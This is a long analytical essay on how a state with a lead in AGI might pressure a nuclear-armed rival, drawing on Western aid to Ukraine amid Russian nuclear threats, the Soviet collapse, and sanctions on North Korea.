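| No-fly zone | NATO refused in March 2022 | Putin, March 2022: any country that imposed one would be joining the war | NATO pilots stayed out |
| HIMARS rocket launchers, firing about 80 km | United States agreed in June 2022, on condition that Ukraine did not fire them into Russia | Putin, June 2022: longer-range missiles would lead Russia to hit new targets | Russia struck Kyiv the same day, for the first time in over a month |
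| Western tanks | Germany and the United States agreed in January 2023 | Putin, February 2023: Russia's response would go beyond armoured vehicles | Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals |
| F-16 fighters | Biden refused in January 2023 and backed pilot training in May; the first aircraft were in Ukraine by August 2024 | Foreign minister Lavrov, July 2023: Russia would regard them as able to carry nuclear weapons | Russia did not attack the donor countries |
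| ATACMS missiles, reaching up to 300 km | Withheld in 2022; Ukraine first used a shorter-range version in October 2023 and had the longer-range one by April 2024 | Foreign ministry, September 2022: supplying them would make the United States a party to the war | Putin called the delivery a mistake |
| American missiles fired into Russia | United States allowed shorter-range rockets near Kharkiv from May 2024 and ATACMS from November 2024 | Putin, September 2024: long-range strikes would mean that NATO countries were at war with Russia | Russia revised its nuclear doctrine and fired a new missile at Dnipro |

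The last column lists events that followed each Western decision, though the decision did not necessarily cause them. For example, when Putin suspended New START, he also complained about Ukrainian drone attacks on Russian bomber bases two months earlier.

Russia's threats were most successful at deterrence. NATO did not enter the war, which is what Moscow most needed. The threats were much less successful at compellence, because weapons were already flowing to Ukraine. Western governments had in effect adopted Schelling's salami tactics, increasing their support in steps that were each too small to be worth a nuclear war to Moscow. They sent a few rocket launchers, then a few dozen tanks, and by 2024 Ukraine was firing American missiles into Russia, which would have seemed reckless in March 2022.

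Many Western restrictions also resembled the thresholds that Bowen recommends to a state using force against a nuclear rival. They limited where Ukraine could fire the weapons, how far the weapons could reach and how many Ukraine received at once. But each limit protected targets that Ukraine wanted to hit, such as the airfields Russian aircraft used for bombing raids on Ukraine.

### The nuclear alarm of autumn 2022

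In September 2022 Ukraine broke through near Kharkiv and recovered thousands of square kilometres within days. Putin responded on 21 September by calling up 300,000 reservists. He said Russia would use all the means at its disposal to defend itself, adding that this was not a bluff. On 30 September he announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions, none of which his army fully controlled. Under Russian law, a Ukrainian advance there could now count as an attack on Russia.

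American officials took the danger more seriously than at any other time in the war. Biden said on 6 October that the world had not faced such a prospect of Armageddon since the Cuban missile crisis. Bob Woodward reports in *War* (2024) that American intelligence put the chance of Russia using a tactical nuclear weapon at 50 per cent if Ukraine surrounded the Russian troops near Kherson, in the south. On 23 October the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, called his Western counterparts and alleged that Ukraine was preparing a radioactive "dirty bomb". They rejected the claim and worried that it was a pretext.

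*Threading the Needle* notes that a state can threaten to use a tactical nuclear weapon to avoid a costly concession, even when its survival is not at stake. If the challenger believes the threat, it may suffer what Bowen calls "substrategic paralysis". America's strong second-strike capability did not stop officials in Washington from believing Russia's nuclear threat.

They responded by warning Moscow, privately and publicly, of catastrophic consequences. The CIA director, William Burns, repeated the warning to the head of Russian foreign intelligence in November. China's president, Xi Jinping, also spoke out against the use or threat of nuclear weapons. On 27 October Putin said that Russia saw no political or military point in a nuclear strike on Ukraine. Two weeks later his troops withdrew from the city of Kherson across the Dnipro River.

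Russia gave up the only regional capital it had captured since February, six weeks after declaring it Russian forever. Annexation had evidently not moved Russia's nuclear threshold to the new border. But this can't show that American fears were exaggerated, because Russia got its troops out and the encirclement that worried Washington never happened. An AGI leader might be able to surround an army much more reliably than Ukraine could, and would then have to decide whether to leave that army a way out.

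### Kursk, the new doctrine and the bomber bases

On 6 August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region with some Western vehicles, without telling Washington beforehand. Within a week they claimed to hold about 1,000 square kilometres. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, had carried out the first large ground invasion of Russia since the Second World War.

Putin sent reinforcements and called the response a counter-terrorist operation. North Korea later sent some 10,000 soldiers to help. Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2024) reported in December that Russia was still trying to recover the southern part of the Kursk region. In March 2025, Russia retook Sudzha, the main town Ukraine held there. Russia never used a nuclear weapon. Losing the land was humiliating, but it did not endanger the state because the area was less than 0.01 per cent of Russia's territory and far from Moscow.

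Russia rewrote its nuclear doctrine a few months later. The earlier text allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the very existence of the state. The version Putin signed on 19 November 2024 lowered the threshold to a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus. Lemon's *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War ‘Inching Closer’ With NATO* highlights another change, which lets Russia consider nuclear use in response to conventional aggression supported by a nuclear-armed country. The Ukrainian article *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* adds that Russia could also consider it after receiving information that cruise missiles or drones are crossing its border in large numbers.

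Putin announced the changes to Russia's nuclear doctrine in September 2024, while Western governments were debating whether to let Ukraine fire Western missiles deep into Russia. He signed them in November, two days after news broke that Biden had agreed. Ukraine fired ATACMS missiles at Russia's Bryansk region the day he signed. On 21 November Russia struck the city of Dnipro with the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile designed to carry nuclear warheads, though this one carried none. Russia warned Washington about half an hour before the launch, which suggests that Putin wanted to frighten the Americans without causing an accident.

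On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near air bases across Russia, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed. Many were bombers that can carry nuclear weapons but had been launching conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, an example of entanglement. Putin told President Trump that he would have to respond, and a few days later Russia attacked Kyiv and other cities with missiles and drones, as it had already been doing.

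Russia could claim, based on the wording of its doctrine, that it has had grounds for nuclear use several times since 2024. *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Dmitry Medvedev, the former president and now deputy head of the Security Council, made roughly that claim on 23 November 2026. But Medvedev also said that Moscow had not yet seen a direct need to use the weapons. A laggard's published doctrine would therefore give an AGI leader only limited guidance on when the laggard would use nuclear weapons, as is the case with Kidwai's four conditions for Pakistan.

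### Did the threats work?

Park argues that Russia's nuclear threats worked because the danger of war with Russia confined the United States, Britain and France to indirect means such as missiles and intelligence. The refusal to send troops or impose a no-fly zone supports this, as does Biden's own explanation. But Park goes too far in calling the resulting ceiling on support "exceptionally rigid". Limits on almost every form of support short of direct intervention loosened between 2022 and 2024. If both sides had known exactly where the ceiling was, the West would have had little reason to wait two years before sending missiles.

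A second view is that the West deterred itself. President Zelensky said in August 2024, while his troops were in Kursk, that the "naive, illusory" idea of Russian red lines had collapsed. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that favours more aid to Ukraine, regards Medvedev's warnings as part of a centralised Kremlin campaign to frighten Western publics and slow the delivery of weapons. On this view, Moscow never intended to carry out its threats, and Ukrainians died because Western governments were too cautious.

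Russia's empty threats are good evidence that its stated red lines were not its real ones, but weaker evidence that faster action would have been safe. If each of six steps had carried a 5 per cent risk of nuclear use, there would still have been a 74 per cent chance of completing all six without it. The absence of nuclear use would therefore be unsurprising even at a level of risk that few governments would knowingly accept for a shipment of tanks.

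The political scientist Janice Gross Stein offers a third explanation in *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023). She argues that the Biden administration could not know Putin's threshold in advance, and perhaps Putin did not know it either, so officials learned by taking a limited step, watching how Russia reacted, and then deciding on the next. Defenders of this approach think gradual steps controlled escalation because no single delivery gave Moscow a reason to treat the war as a different kind of war.

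Stein's account describes the decisions well, but it is hard to show that the gradual pace prevented escalation. If Russia never meant to use nuclear weapons over arms deliveries, the outcome would have been the same at any pace. The Kursk incursion and the attack on the bombers come closest to a test, since both were sudden and Ukraine had not cleared either with Washington. Russia's mild reaction suggests the West had more room to act than American officials had assumed. But Ukraine carried out both operations, and Moscow might have reacted differently to NATO troops.

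Fear of nuclear war was only one cause of delay. American generals thought the Abrams tank was hard to maintain, the Pentagon had few ATACMS to spare, and pilots needed many months to learn to fly the F-16. European factories made only about half the million shells that the European Union had promised by March 2024. A dispute in Congress held up some $60 billion in aid for half a year. None of this had much to do with Putin's threats, so Russia's nuclear arsenal protected Russia less than the gap between what the coalition owned and what Ukraine received would suggest.

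Some of these explanations are compatible. Russian threats probably kept NATO out of the fighting, or at least removed any temptation to join. The delays in supplying particular weapons look more like excessive caution, though that is easier to say in hindsight.

The drawbacks of increasing aid gradually are clearer than the benefits. Russia spent the winter of 2022–23 laying minefields and digging trenches across southern Ukraine, and these defenses stopped the offensive that Ukraine launched in June 2023 with newly arrived Western tanks. By the time the United States was considering whether to allow ATACMS strikes inside Russia, its officials said that most of the Russian aircraft dropping glide bombs had moved out of range. An AGI leader that used its advantages one at a time would give a laggard similar chances to adapt. This would matter less if the leader were improving faster than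 the laggard could adapt, but a short-lived lead could end before the leader learned how far it could safely go.

### The war in December 2026

Russia's advance has nearly stopped. According to ISW's George Barros, quoted in Charter 97's *ISW* (2026), Russia captured under 200 square kilometres in 2026, compared with more than 4,500 in 2025. Barros calls 2026 Ukraine's best year on the battlefield since 2022. Cole (2026) reports in *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* that in October Russia lost more ground than it took for the second month running, and that ISW judged its forces had "lost the initiative" in much of the theatre.

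Counts of the territory that changed hands in November differ. ISW gives Russia a net gain of less than 20 square kilometres, according to an Al Jazeera report carried by Dominican Republic Post as *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026). Kostenko (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, reports another count, in which Ukraine regained 88 square kilometres. Counting is difficult partly because Russian soldiers now slip forward in small groups without controlling the ground behind them. If ISW had included such areas, its Russian total would have been 232 square kilometres. Two years earlier, ISW had credited Russia with about 839 square kilometres in a single month, some of it in Kursk.

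The Ukrainian general staff put Russian losses at 68,104 in November, the highest monthly figure of the war, and at 1,658,374 since the invasion. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026) notes that the general staff's bulletins do not separate the dead from the wounded. Ukraine also has an interest in reporting a high number. Barros's average for the year, more than 20,000 killed and wounded a month, is much lower but still very high for so little land gained.

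Russia can still hurt Ukraine from the air. Zelensky said it launched about 1,960 drones at Ukrainian cities in one week, and on 1 December its missiles and drones hit the bridges over the Dnipro in Kyiv, cutting transport between the two halves of the capital for several hours. Attacks that week killed at least 33 civilians. Western interceptors have shot down many of the missiles, but NATO withheld its own aircraft in March 2022 and still does not use them to defend Ukrainian cities.

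Peace talks have achieved little. The latest round, in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, produced an agreement in principle to exchange 1,000 prisoners from each side. Dixon and Beznosiuk (2026) complain in *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027* that Russian negotiators said they had no mandate even to discuss stopping strikes on the power grid. Fenbert (2026) reports in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* that by 5 December nobody had set a date for the next round. France and Britain accused Moscow of "blatant stalling tactics".

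Zoria (2026) reports in *Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands* that Zelensky is willing to freeze the war along the present front line, while Russia wants about 6,000 square kilometres more. Russia could have taken that much land in about 16 months at its 2025 pace, but would need at least 30 years at its 2026 pace. Moscow is asking in negotiations for land its army has shown little recent ability to take, perhaps hoping that bombing or American impatience will make Ukraine give it up.

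The nuclear warnings have continued without much visible effect. Putin said on 1 October that the world was living through a dangerous moment and that nuclear weapons must never be used, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment* (2026). In mid-November Putin, Trump and Xi signed a declaration that nuclear war cannot be won. Medvedev's article appeared the following week, and a few days later a Russian diplomat in Vienna accused NATO of rehearsing "a direct path to nuclear war". Jared Kushner, one of Trump's envoys, said that Putin had promised American negotiators not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Lemon notes that nobody has independently verified these assurances. New START expired in February, so no treaty now limits the deployed warheads of Russia or the United States.

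After nearly five years, Western support has helped Ukraine survive as an independent state and nearly halt a much larger army. The Ukrainians did the fighting, increasingly with drones they built themselves, so the West deserves only part of the credit. Russia still holds about a fifth of the country and has not accepted a ceasefire. Western weapons and money have made further conquest extremely expensive for Moscow, but they have not compelled it to return the land it took in 2022 or to stop bombing.

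An AGI leader could probably do better than this through a partner. It might supply hundreds of thousands of interceptors, or drones that made an occupied province impossible to hold. But the closer this help came to driving the laggard's army out completely, the more the war would resemble October 2022, when Washington most feared what a Ukrainian victory might lead to. The leader would also need a partner willing to take the casualties. Ukraine was fighting for its existence, and few countries would fight as hard just to weaken someone else's rival.

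## The Soviet collapse: prevailing over a nuclear rival without war

The Soviet collapse is the closest case to what an AGI leader would hope for. Between 1988 and 1991, the Soviet Union withdrew its army from Afghanistan, let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, accepted a united Germany inside NATO, and finally dissolved in December 1991. It gave all this up without fighting to keep it, although it had about 30,000 nuclear warheads. Moscow has conceded far less in Ukraine, where Western support has nearly halted Russia's army but has not made it give back land.

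For decades Western governments had wanted Moscow to cut its forces and loosen its hold on Eastern Europe, but they did not press for the Soviet Union to break up. In August 1991 President George H. W. Bush went to Kyiv and warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism". Outside pressure may therefore explain the Soviet retreat from Europe better than it explains the end of the Soviet state.

### Slower growth and the military burden

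In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) make the fullest case for outside pressure. Soviet growth slowed from 1960 onwards and halved between 1975 and 1980. In the decade before Mikhail Gorbachev took office in 1985, the American economy grew an average of one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy. Before the First World War, a slightly smaller gap between German and British growth had alarmed Britain, even though Britain had started out ahead. The Soviet Union was trying to overtake a richer rival and was falling further behind.

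Nobody knows exactly how far the Soviet economy lagged behind America's. The CIA estimated that Soviet output peaked at 57 per cent of America's in 1970. Many economists think this is too high, partly because Soviet statistics included useless goods. Some put the figure for the 1980s closer to a third.

The same uncertainty affects estimates of the military burden, which Brooks and Wohlforth put at 15 to 20 per cent of GDP in the early 1980s. Matching American military spending, which was about 6 per cent of American GDP in the mid-1980s, would have taken 12 per cent of Soviet GDP if the Soviet economy was half the size of America's, and 18 per cent if it was a third. A Soviet burden two and a half to four times the American one fits these figures better than Brooks and Wohlforth's estimate of at least four times, but even this lower range is extraordinary for a country at peace.

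The Soviet Union's allies added to its economic burden. Moscow sent Eastern Europe oil and raw materials that it could have sold elsewhere, and most of the goods it got in return were too poorly made to sell on the world market. At a summit in 1984, it bluntly told its allies to start supplying the products it needed.

### Ogarkov's alarm and the technology embargo

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, worried about American plans to link sensors, computers and guided missiles so that they could find and destroy tank columns far behind the front. In a newspaper interview in May 1984, he said such weapons were bringing conventional forces close to weapons of mass destruction in effectiveness. The Soviet Union's great advantage in Europe was its number of tanks, and the new weapons threatened to cancel that advantage without the use of nuclear weapons.

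The American journalist Leslie Gelb later recalled Ogarkov telling him that modern weapons depended on computers, that American children played with computers, and that the Soviet defence ministry did not have one in every office. Ogarkov wondered whether his country could have the economic revolution it needed without a political one. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States made almost 8.7 million.

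Western export controls made it harder for the Soviet Union to catch up. Since the early Cold War, the United States and its allies had jointly banned the sale of militarily useful technology to the Soviet bloc. Soviet agents and willing foreign firms got around parts of the ban, and Soviet engineers copied IBM computers. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that such copying became less useful in the 1980s because Western companies had begun to pool their research. One study of information technology and biotechnology counted an average of 6.5 new alliances between firms a year in the early 1970s and 271 a year in 1984–87. The Soviet Union was outside this network. In 1987 it legalised foreign investment for the first time since the 1920s, and its leaders understood that the West would relax its restrictions only if Soviet foreign policy became less threatening.

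Most of the lag still had domestic causes. According to Gorbachev, 20 of the 25 billion roubles the country spent on science went to military research. Soviet managers also had little reason to adopt anything new. The embargo is the easiest part of the Western effort for an AGI leader to copy, by restricting a laggard's access to chips. But the embargo hurt Moscow as much as it did because the Soviet economy was bad at inventing substitutes, and a laggard with competitive firms would be better at it.

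### Star Wars

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to intercept Soviet missiles, partly from space. Some of his admirers believe SDI won the Cold War by confronting Moscow with a race it could not afford. Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, writes in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that he has long felt it played some role.

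The best evidence on the Soviet side comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. Podvig uses them in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* to reconstruct what Moscow did. In July 1985 the leadership approved two huge programmes of missile defence and space weapons, but most of the projects already existed. The defence industry had repackaged them as a response to Reagan to secure funding. Many never got beyond paper research.

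The most ambitious of these projects was Skif-DM, a mock-up of an orbiting laser station. It was launched in May 1987 but failed to reach orbit because of a software error. Before the launch, Gorbachev's government had cancelled most of the experiments on board, fearing that they would undermine its arms control proposals.

Soviet engineers had meanwhile found cheaper ways to counter SDI, such as decoys, missiles that burned out faster, and weapons to shoot down the American satellites. One design gave a heavy missile eight separate second stages, so that a defence would have eight targets to hit early in the flight instead of one. Once it had such plans, Moscow stopped insisting that Washington limit SDI before the two sides cut their arsenals. Podvig concludes that SDI delayed arms control and put no measurable strain on the Soviet economy.

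This refutes the claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union, but it doesn't show that Soviet leaders were indifferent to a longer race. In October 1986, a week before meeting Reagan in Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo that if a new round of the arms race began, "we will lose it, because we are already at the limit of our capabilities". SDI could still have made Soviet leaders more pessimistic about the future, even if it cost Moscow little. But Podvig finds that shifting money from military to civilian uses became a prominent issue in the documents only in about 1988, after the main decisions about SDI. An AGI leader should expect a laggard to look for the same kind of cheap countermeasures, and perhaps to find them.

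### Material decline or new ideas

Brooks and Wohlforth think decline pushed the Soviet leadership towards retreat whatever its members believed. Gorbachev began by increasing military spending and escalating the war in Afghanistan. He made his radical concessions only after his plan to speed up the economy had failed. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the armed forces by half a million troops. The Politburo considered telling the public how much defence really cost, but Gorbachev objected that people would then think the cut absurdly small.

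English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, argues that Brooks and Wohlforth give too much weight to material causes and too little to the "new thinkers", the reform-minded scholars and officials on whom Gorbachev drew. English's book on the subject traces Gorbachev's foreign policy to an intellectual revolution among them. English accepts that economic decline was necessary for reform to begin, but thinks that most of the old leadership would have muddled through indefinitely, that many officials obstructed arms control, and that Gorbachev intended radical change from the start.

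Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, reply that they called retreat the most likely response, not an inevitable one. They argue that if hard-liners had a serious alternative, someone should have found it. English offers a plan that Ogarkov's deputy, General Makhmut Gareev, described years later. Under it, the Soviet Union would have abandoned costly clients in the Third World, stayed out of Afghanistan and stopped matching the United States weapon for weapon. As Brooks and Wohlforth point out, that is itself a retreat. Gareev also wanted a crash programme in microelectronics, though the military was already taking most of the country's research money.

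The absence of a worked-out alternative is weaker evidence than they suggest, because governments often carry on without one. Timing is also a problem for their account. In *Ideology and the Cold War*, Kramer doubts that the archives will ever fully vindicate either side, but he also notes that Politburo transcripts from 1980 were already full of worry about Soviet power, and that none of Gorbachev's predecessors would have considered his liberalising steps.

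Trachtenberg (2014), in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, argues that Gorbachev's predecessors had already retreated further than most people realise. In December 1981 the Polish government was losing control to Solidarity, an independent trade union that had become a mass opposition movement. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the Politburo that Soviet troops would not go in even if Solidarity took over. He worried that Western sanctions would be "very burdensome". Nobody at the meeting objected. Three days later the Polish army imposed martial law, so this position was never tested.

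Trachtenberg also argues that Soviet leaders had known about the economic problem since the late 1960s. If so, decline alone worked very slowly, since the Soviet Union kept Eastern Europe for some twenty more years and, for part of that time, intervened in Angola, Ethiopia and Afghanistan. Economic decline probably explains why the old policy could not last. Gorbachev's beliefs do more to explain why it ended when it did, and why he refused to use force against crowds in Leipzig and Prague in 1989, whereas China's leaders had sent tanks against crowds in Beijing that June.

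### Failed reform and nationalism

The economy Gorbachev inherited was stagnant, but it was not collapsing. Brooks and Wohlforth's figures show how much worse it became under him:

| Year | Change in output | Budget deficit, share of GDP | Internal debt, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | +4.1% | 2.4% | 20% |
| 1987 | +1.3% | 6.2% | 22% |
| 1988 | +2.1% | 8.8% | 36% |
| 1989 | +1.5% | 11% | 43% |
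| 1990 | −12% | 14% | 55% |
| 1991 | −13% | 20% | no figure |

Low oil prices after 1985 and a campaign against alcohol, which was heavily taxed, reduced the government's income. A law that took effect in 1988 let factory managers keep more of their revenue and raise wages, but left most prices fixed. People had more money and less to buy with it. In *Collapse* (2021), the historian Vladislav Zubok blames such reforms more than Western pressure for destroying the Soviet state's finances.

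Gorbachev also weakened the Communist Party, which held the fifteen Soviet republics together. The National Interest's *How the Soviet Union Thought Itself to Death* puts most weight on glasnost, the policy of openness, which let people examine Soviet history and conclude that the whole experiment had been a mistake. Freer elections then gave nationalists in the republics a way to take power. Katz's *The Decline Of Soviet Power* quotes Gorbachev's warning that ethnic tension could endanger "the destiny and integrity of our state". Lithuania declared independence in March 1990. The political scientist Mark Beissinger has shown how each republic's success encouraged others, including those where few people had wanted to leave.

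In August 1991 hard-liners, including Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov, tried to seize power and failed within three days. Yazov was trying to stop the Soviet Union's break-up, but he has since said that there was no alternative to reducing its military commitments. In December more than 90 per cent of Ukrainian voters chose independence, and a week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve the union.

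Western pressure contributed to the collapse because it was one reason Moscow attempted reform. But no one in Washington could have predicted that a change in Soviet wage rules and a burst of debate about history would bring down the state, and Bush would have preferred to keep Gorbachev in power. An AGI leader could worsen a laggard's economic problems, but it would have much less influence over whether the laggard's government responded with reforms that led to its own collapse.

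### Whether nuclear weapons made retreat safe

The Soviet Union lost more than 20 million people after Germany invaded in 1941, and Stalin occupied Eastern Europe partly to keep future invaders at a distance. Daniel Deudney and John Ikenberry argue in *Pushing and pulling* that nuclear weapons made this buffer unnecessary because they freed Moscow from the fear of invasion, while making its own expansion too dangerous. The democracies on Soviet borders also had no wish to attack. The Soviet leadership could therefore let Poland go in 1989 without expecting an invasion through it.

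Brooks and Wohlforth, in a footnote, accept a modest form of this argument. They argue that nuclear weapons changed little in the 1980s and so can't explain why Moscow retreated when it did, but that they provided a margin of safety that made retreat easier to accept. Craig (2012), in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse*, objects that the nuclear revolution has to be central to any explanation of the Soviet collapse.

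There is good evidence that many Soviet officials doubted their arsenal would survive an American attack. A 2017 article by Brendan Green and Austin Long makes this case from Soviet and East European sources. American submarines were trailing Soviet missile submarines, American missiles were becoming more accurate, and the Pentagon was working on ways to find mobile launchers and cut off Soviet commanders. The Soviet Union responded by building Perimeter, a system that could order retaliation even if Soviet leaders were dead. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, on Green's later book, describes the broader theory behind this work, which holds that nuclear stalemate is fragile and that states compete partly to strain a rival's resources over the long term.

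Soviet fear was greatest in 1983. The KGB had ordered its agents in the West to look for signs of a coming attack, such as lights burning late in government offices. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. On 26 September a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on alert. The first American Pershing II missiles, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes, arrived in West Germany that month.

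Historians disagree about how close the exercise came to causing a war. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger. Simon Miles, who has studied Warsaw Pact records, argues that Soviet leaders never expected an attack during the exercise, but in either case mutual assured destruction did not reassure them.

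Green and Long's evidence and Deudney and Ikenberry's argument concern somewhat different fears, the first of a missile strike and the second of a land invasion. Keeping troops in Poland would not have protected Moscow from a sudden missile strike. It could have helped against an invasion, but no American president could have ordered one with much confidence that every Soviet weapon would be destroyed first. Soviet leaders could therefore doubt their arsenal's safety and still think they no longer needed Eastern Europe.

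Soviet leaders also seem to have become less afraid of a first strike. Gorbachev met Reagan five times, and Podvig thinks the studies of countermeasures gave Moscow the confidence to reduce its arsenal. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that Washington then used the START talks on long-range weapons to shift the nuclear balance in its favour, and that the 1991 treaty was a victory for the American view of stability. If so, Gorbachev accepted a worse nuclear position than he started with. He may have believed the remaining weapons were enough, or he may have had too little bargaining power left to hold out. The first explanation would support Deudney and Ikenberry's argument, but the treaty is consistent with either.

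This gives an AGI leader a reason to leave a laggard's arsenal alone. A government can tolerate losing allies and markets if it is confident of its deterrent, but it may resist while it still can if it expects to lose the deterrent too.

### What would have to carry over to an AGI lead

Time is the condition most in doubt in the AGI case. The Soviet Union had at least a decade, and two on Trachtenberg's account, to notice its decline, try remedies and replace its elderly leaders. Its economy grew one percentage point a year more slowly than that of the United States, and so lost about a tenth of its relative size in a decade. If an AGI leader grew by 30 per cent a year and a laggard by 3 per cent, the laggard would lose as much in about five months. The pressure would be far stronger, but the laggard's leaders would face a much smaller role in the world before they had time to try anything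 else. It is hard to say whether they would accept that role or lash out.

The leading state would also need its rival to have a ruler like Gorbachev. The West did not choose Gorbachev, who came to power after three general secretaries had died in 28 months. A lagging state's government could study his career and conclude that a ruler who relaxes control loses everything. China's leaders have openly drawn that lesson from the Soviet collapse, which Chinese officials still study.

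The leading state has more control over whether its terms are acceptable. Bush avoided celebrating when the Berlin Wall fell. In 1990 West Germany agreed to pay 12 billion marks, and lend another 3 billion, to get Soviet troops out of eastern Germany. The arms treaties formally treated the two sides as equals, and Gorbachev could tell his colleagues that opening to the West would bring investment and technology. Above all, nobody asked him to give up the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons or its government. A state leading in AGI could offer a laggard a share of the new medicines and industries on similar terms, though the laggard would have to trust the leading state to keep supplying them once the gap had grown.

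Even with all these conditions, the collapse was dangerous. During the August coup the plotters cut Gorbachev off from the outside world, and for three days it was unclear who could authorise a nuclear launch. When the union dissolved, more than 3,000 strategic warheads were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Moving them all to Russia took until 1996 and required a good deal of American money.

### Russia's revival

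Some of what the West gained has lasted. Poland, the Czech Republic and the Baltic states are in NATO, and Russia no longer has troops in Germany. But Russia kept its nuclear arsenal and became willing again to use force near its borders. It invaded Georgia in 2008, annexed Crimea in 2014 and began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Russia was already disputing the settlement before most of this. Its leaders complained that NATO's expansion broke Western officials' 1990 assurances, though no treaty contained such a promise. They also objected to American missile defences in Eastern Europe. When President Obama replaced one of the missile defence plans in 2009, critics accused him of appeasing Russia (Deudney and Ikenberry, 2009). A declining state or its successor may soon become dissatisfied with terms the state accepted at its weakest.

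In *Red Glare*, Long (2018) counted over 1,500 deployed Russian strategic warheads and described new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia also revived one of the Soviet answers to Star Wars, a gliding warhead called Albatros. Soviet engineers had tested it twice in 1990, before the break-up interrupted the project. Russia tested it again in 2004 in response to new American missile defences, and put a descendant, Avangard, into service in 2019.

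## North Korea and Iran: pressure on weak states with and without nuclear weapons

The Soviet Union gave up control of Eastern Europe when its economy was perhaps a third to a half the size of America's. North Korea is far weaker. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic strength. Yet North Korea has tested six nuclear weapons since 2006 and built missiles with the range to hit American cities. Iran is much richer than North Korea but had no nuclear weapons, and Israel and the United States attacked it twice within nine months.

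### Twenty years of sanctions on North Korea

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea five days after its nuclear test in October 2006. They covered weapons and luxury goods, and China, the North's main trading partner, enforced them loosely. After more tests in 2016 and 2017, the Council banned the sale of North Korean coal, iron, seafood and textiles, which had earned most of the country's foreign currency, and capped its imports of refined oil. The North's exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's economy shrank by more than 7 per cent over 2017 and 2018.

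The damage from sanctions gave Washington something to bargain with. In Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle Yongbyon, his main nuclear complex, in return for relief from most of the newer sanctions, but he did not offer to surrender the weapons he already had. Trump wanted more, and the summit ended without a deal. In November 2017, before the toughest sanctions had much time to take effect, Kim had already tested a missile able to reach the whole American mainland.

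Lonergan and Poznansky (2023), in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*, list Trump's "maximum pressure" campaign and his threat of "fire and fury" among failed attempts at coercion. They also note that sanctions are hard to lift once imposed, so the target has little reason to expect a reward for giving in. Their judgment that coercion failed is fair when applied to disarmament, which is close to the largest demand anyone could make of North Korea.

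A much smaller demand did better. In August 2015, after landmines maimed two South Korean soldiers, Seoul began broadcasting propaganda across the border through loudspeakers. North Korea threatened to attack, but after three days of talks it expressed regret for the injuries, and Seoul switched the loudspeakers off. Kim's government evidently didn't want its troops to hear the broadcasts. An AGI leader could find many more ways to reach a closed population and might use them to win concessions of this size. But if the broadcasts began to threaten the government's hold on power, they would meet something like Kidwai's condition about political turmoil.

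Enforcement of sanctions on North Korea has weakened since 2022. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that investigated violations, and the monitoring team that eleven governments set up to replace it has no UN authority. Russia and North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty that June. Russia has bought North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine and supplied the North with oil beyond the UN cap. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's economy grew by 3.7 per cent in 2024, its fastest growth in eight years.

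North Korea has also found a new source of income in stolen cryptocurrency. The research firm Chainalysis estimates that North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion worth in 2025, not much less than the country lost in yearly exports because of sanctions.

An AGI leader would face the same difficulty with an embargo on chips or technology. It would need other countries to keep enforcing the embargo for years, including some that would profit from breaking it or had their own quarrel with the leader.

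SIPRI estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough fissile material for up to 40 more. In January 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said North Korea was making enough material each year for 10 to 20 weapons. Two decades of pressure have made North Korea poorer and probably slowed its programme, but its arsenal is larger than ever.

### Artillery and Chinese protection

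North Korea was fairly safe from invasion long before it had nuclear weapons. In 1968 it seized an American intelligence ship, the *Pueblo*, and held the crew for eleven months. The next year it shot down an American surveillance aircraft and killed all 31 men on board. The United States did not retaliate with force either time. It was already fighting in Vietnam, and North Korea had defence treaties with both China and the Soviet Union.

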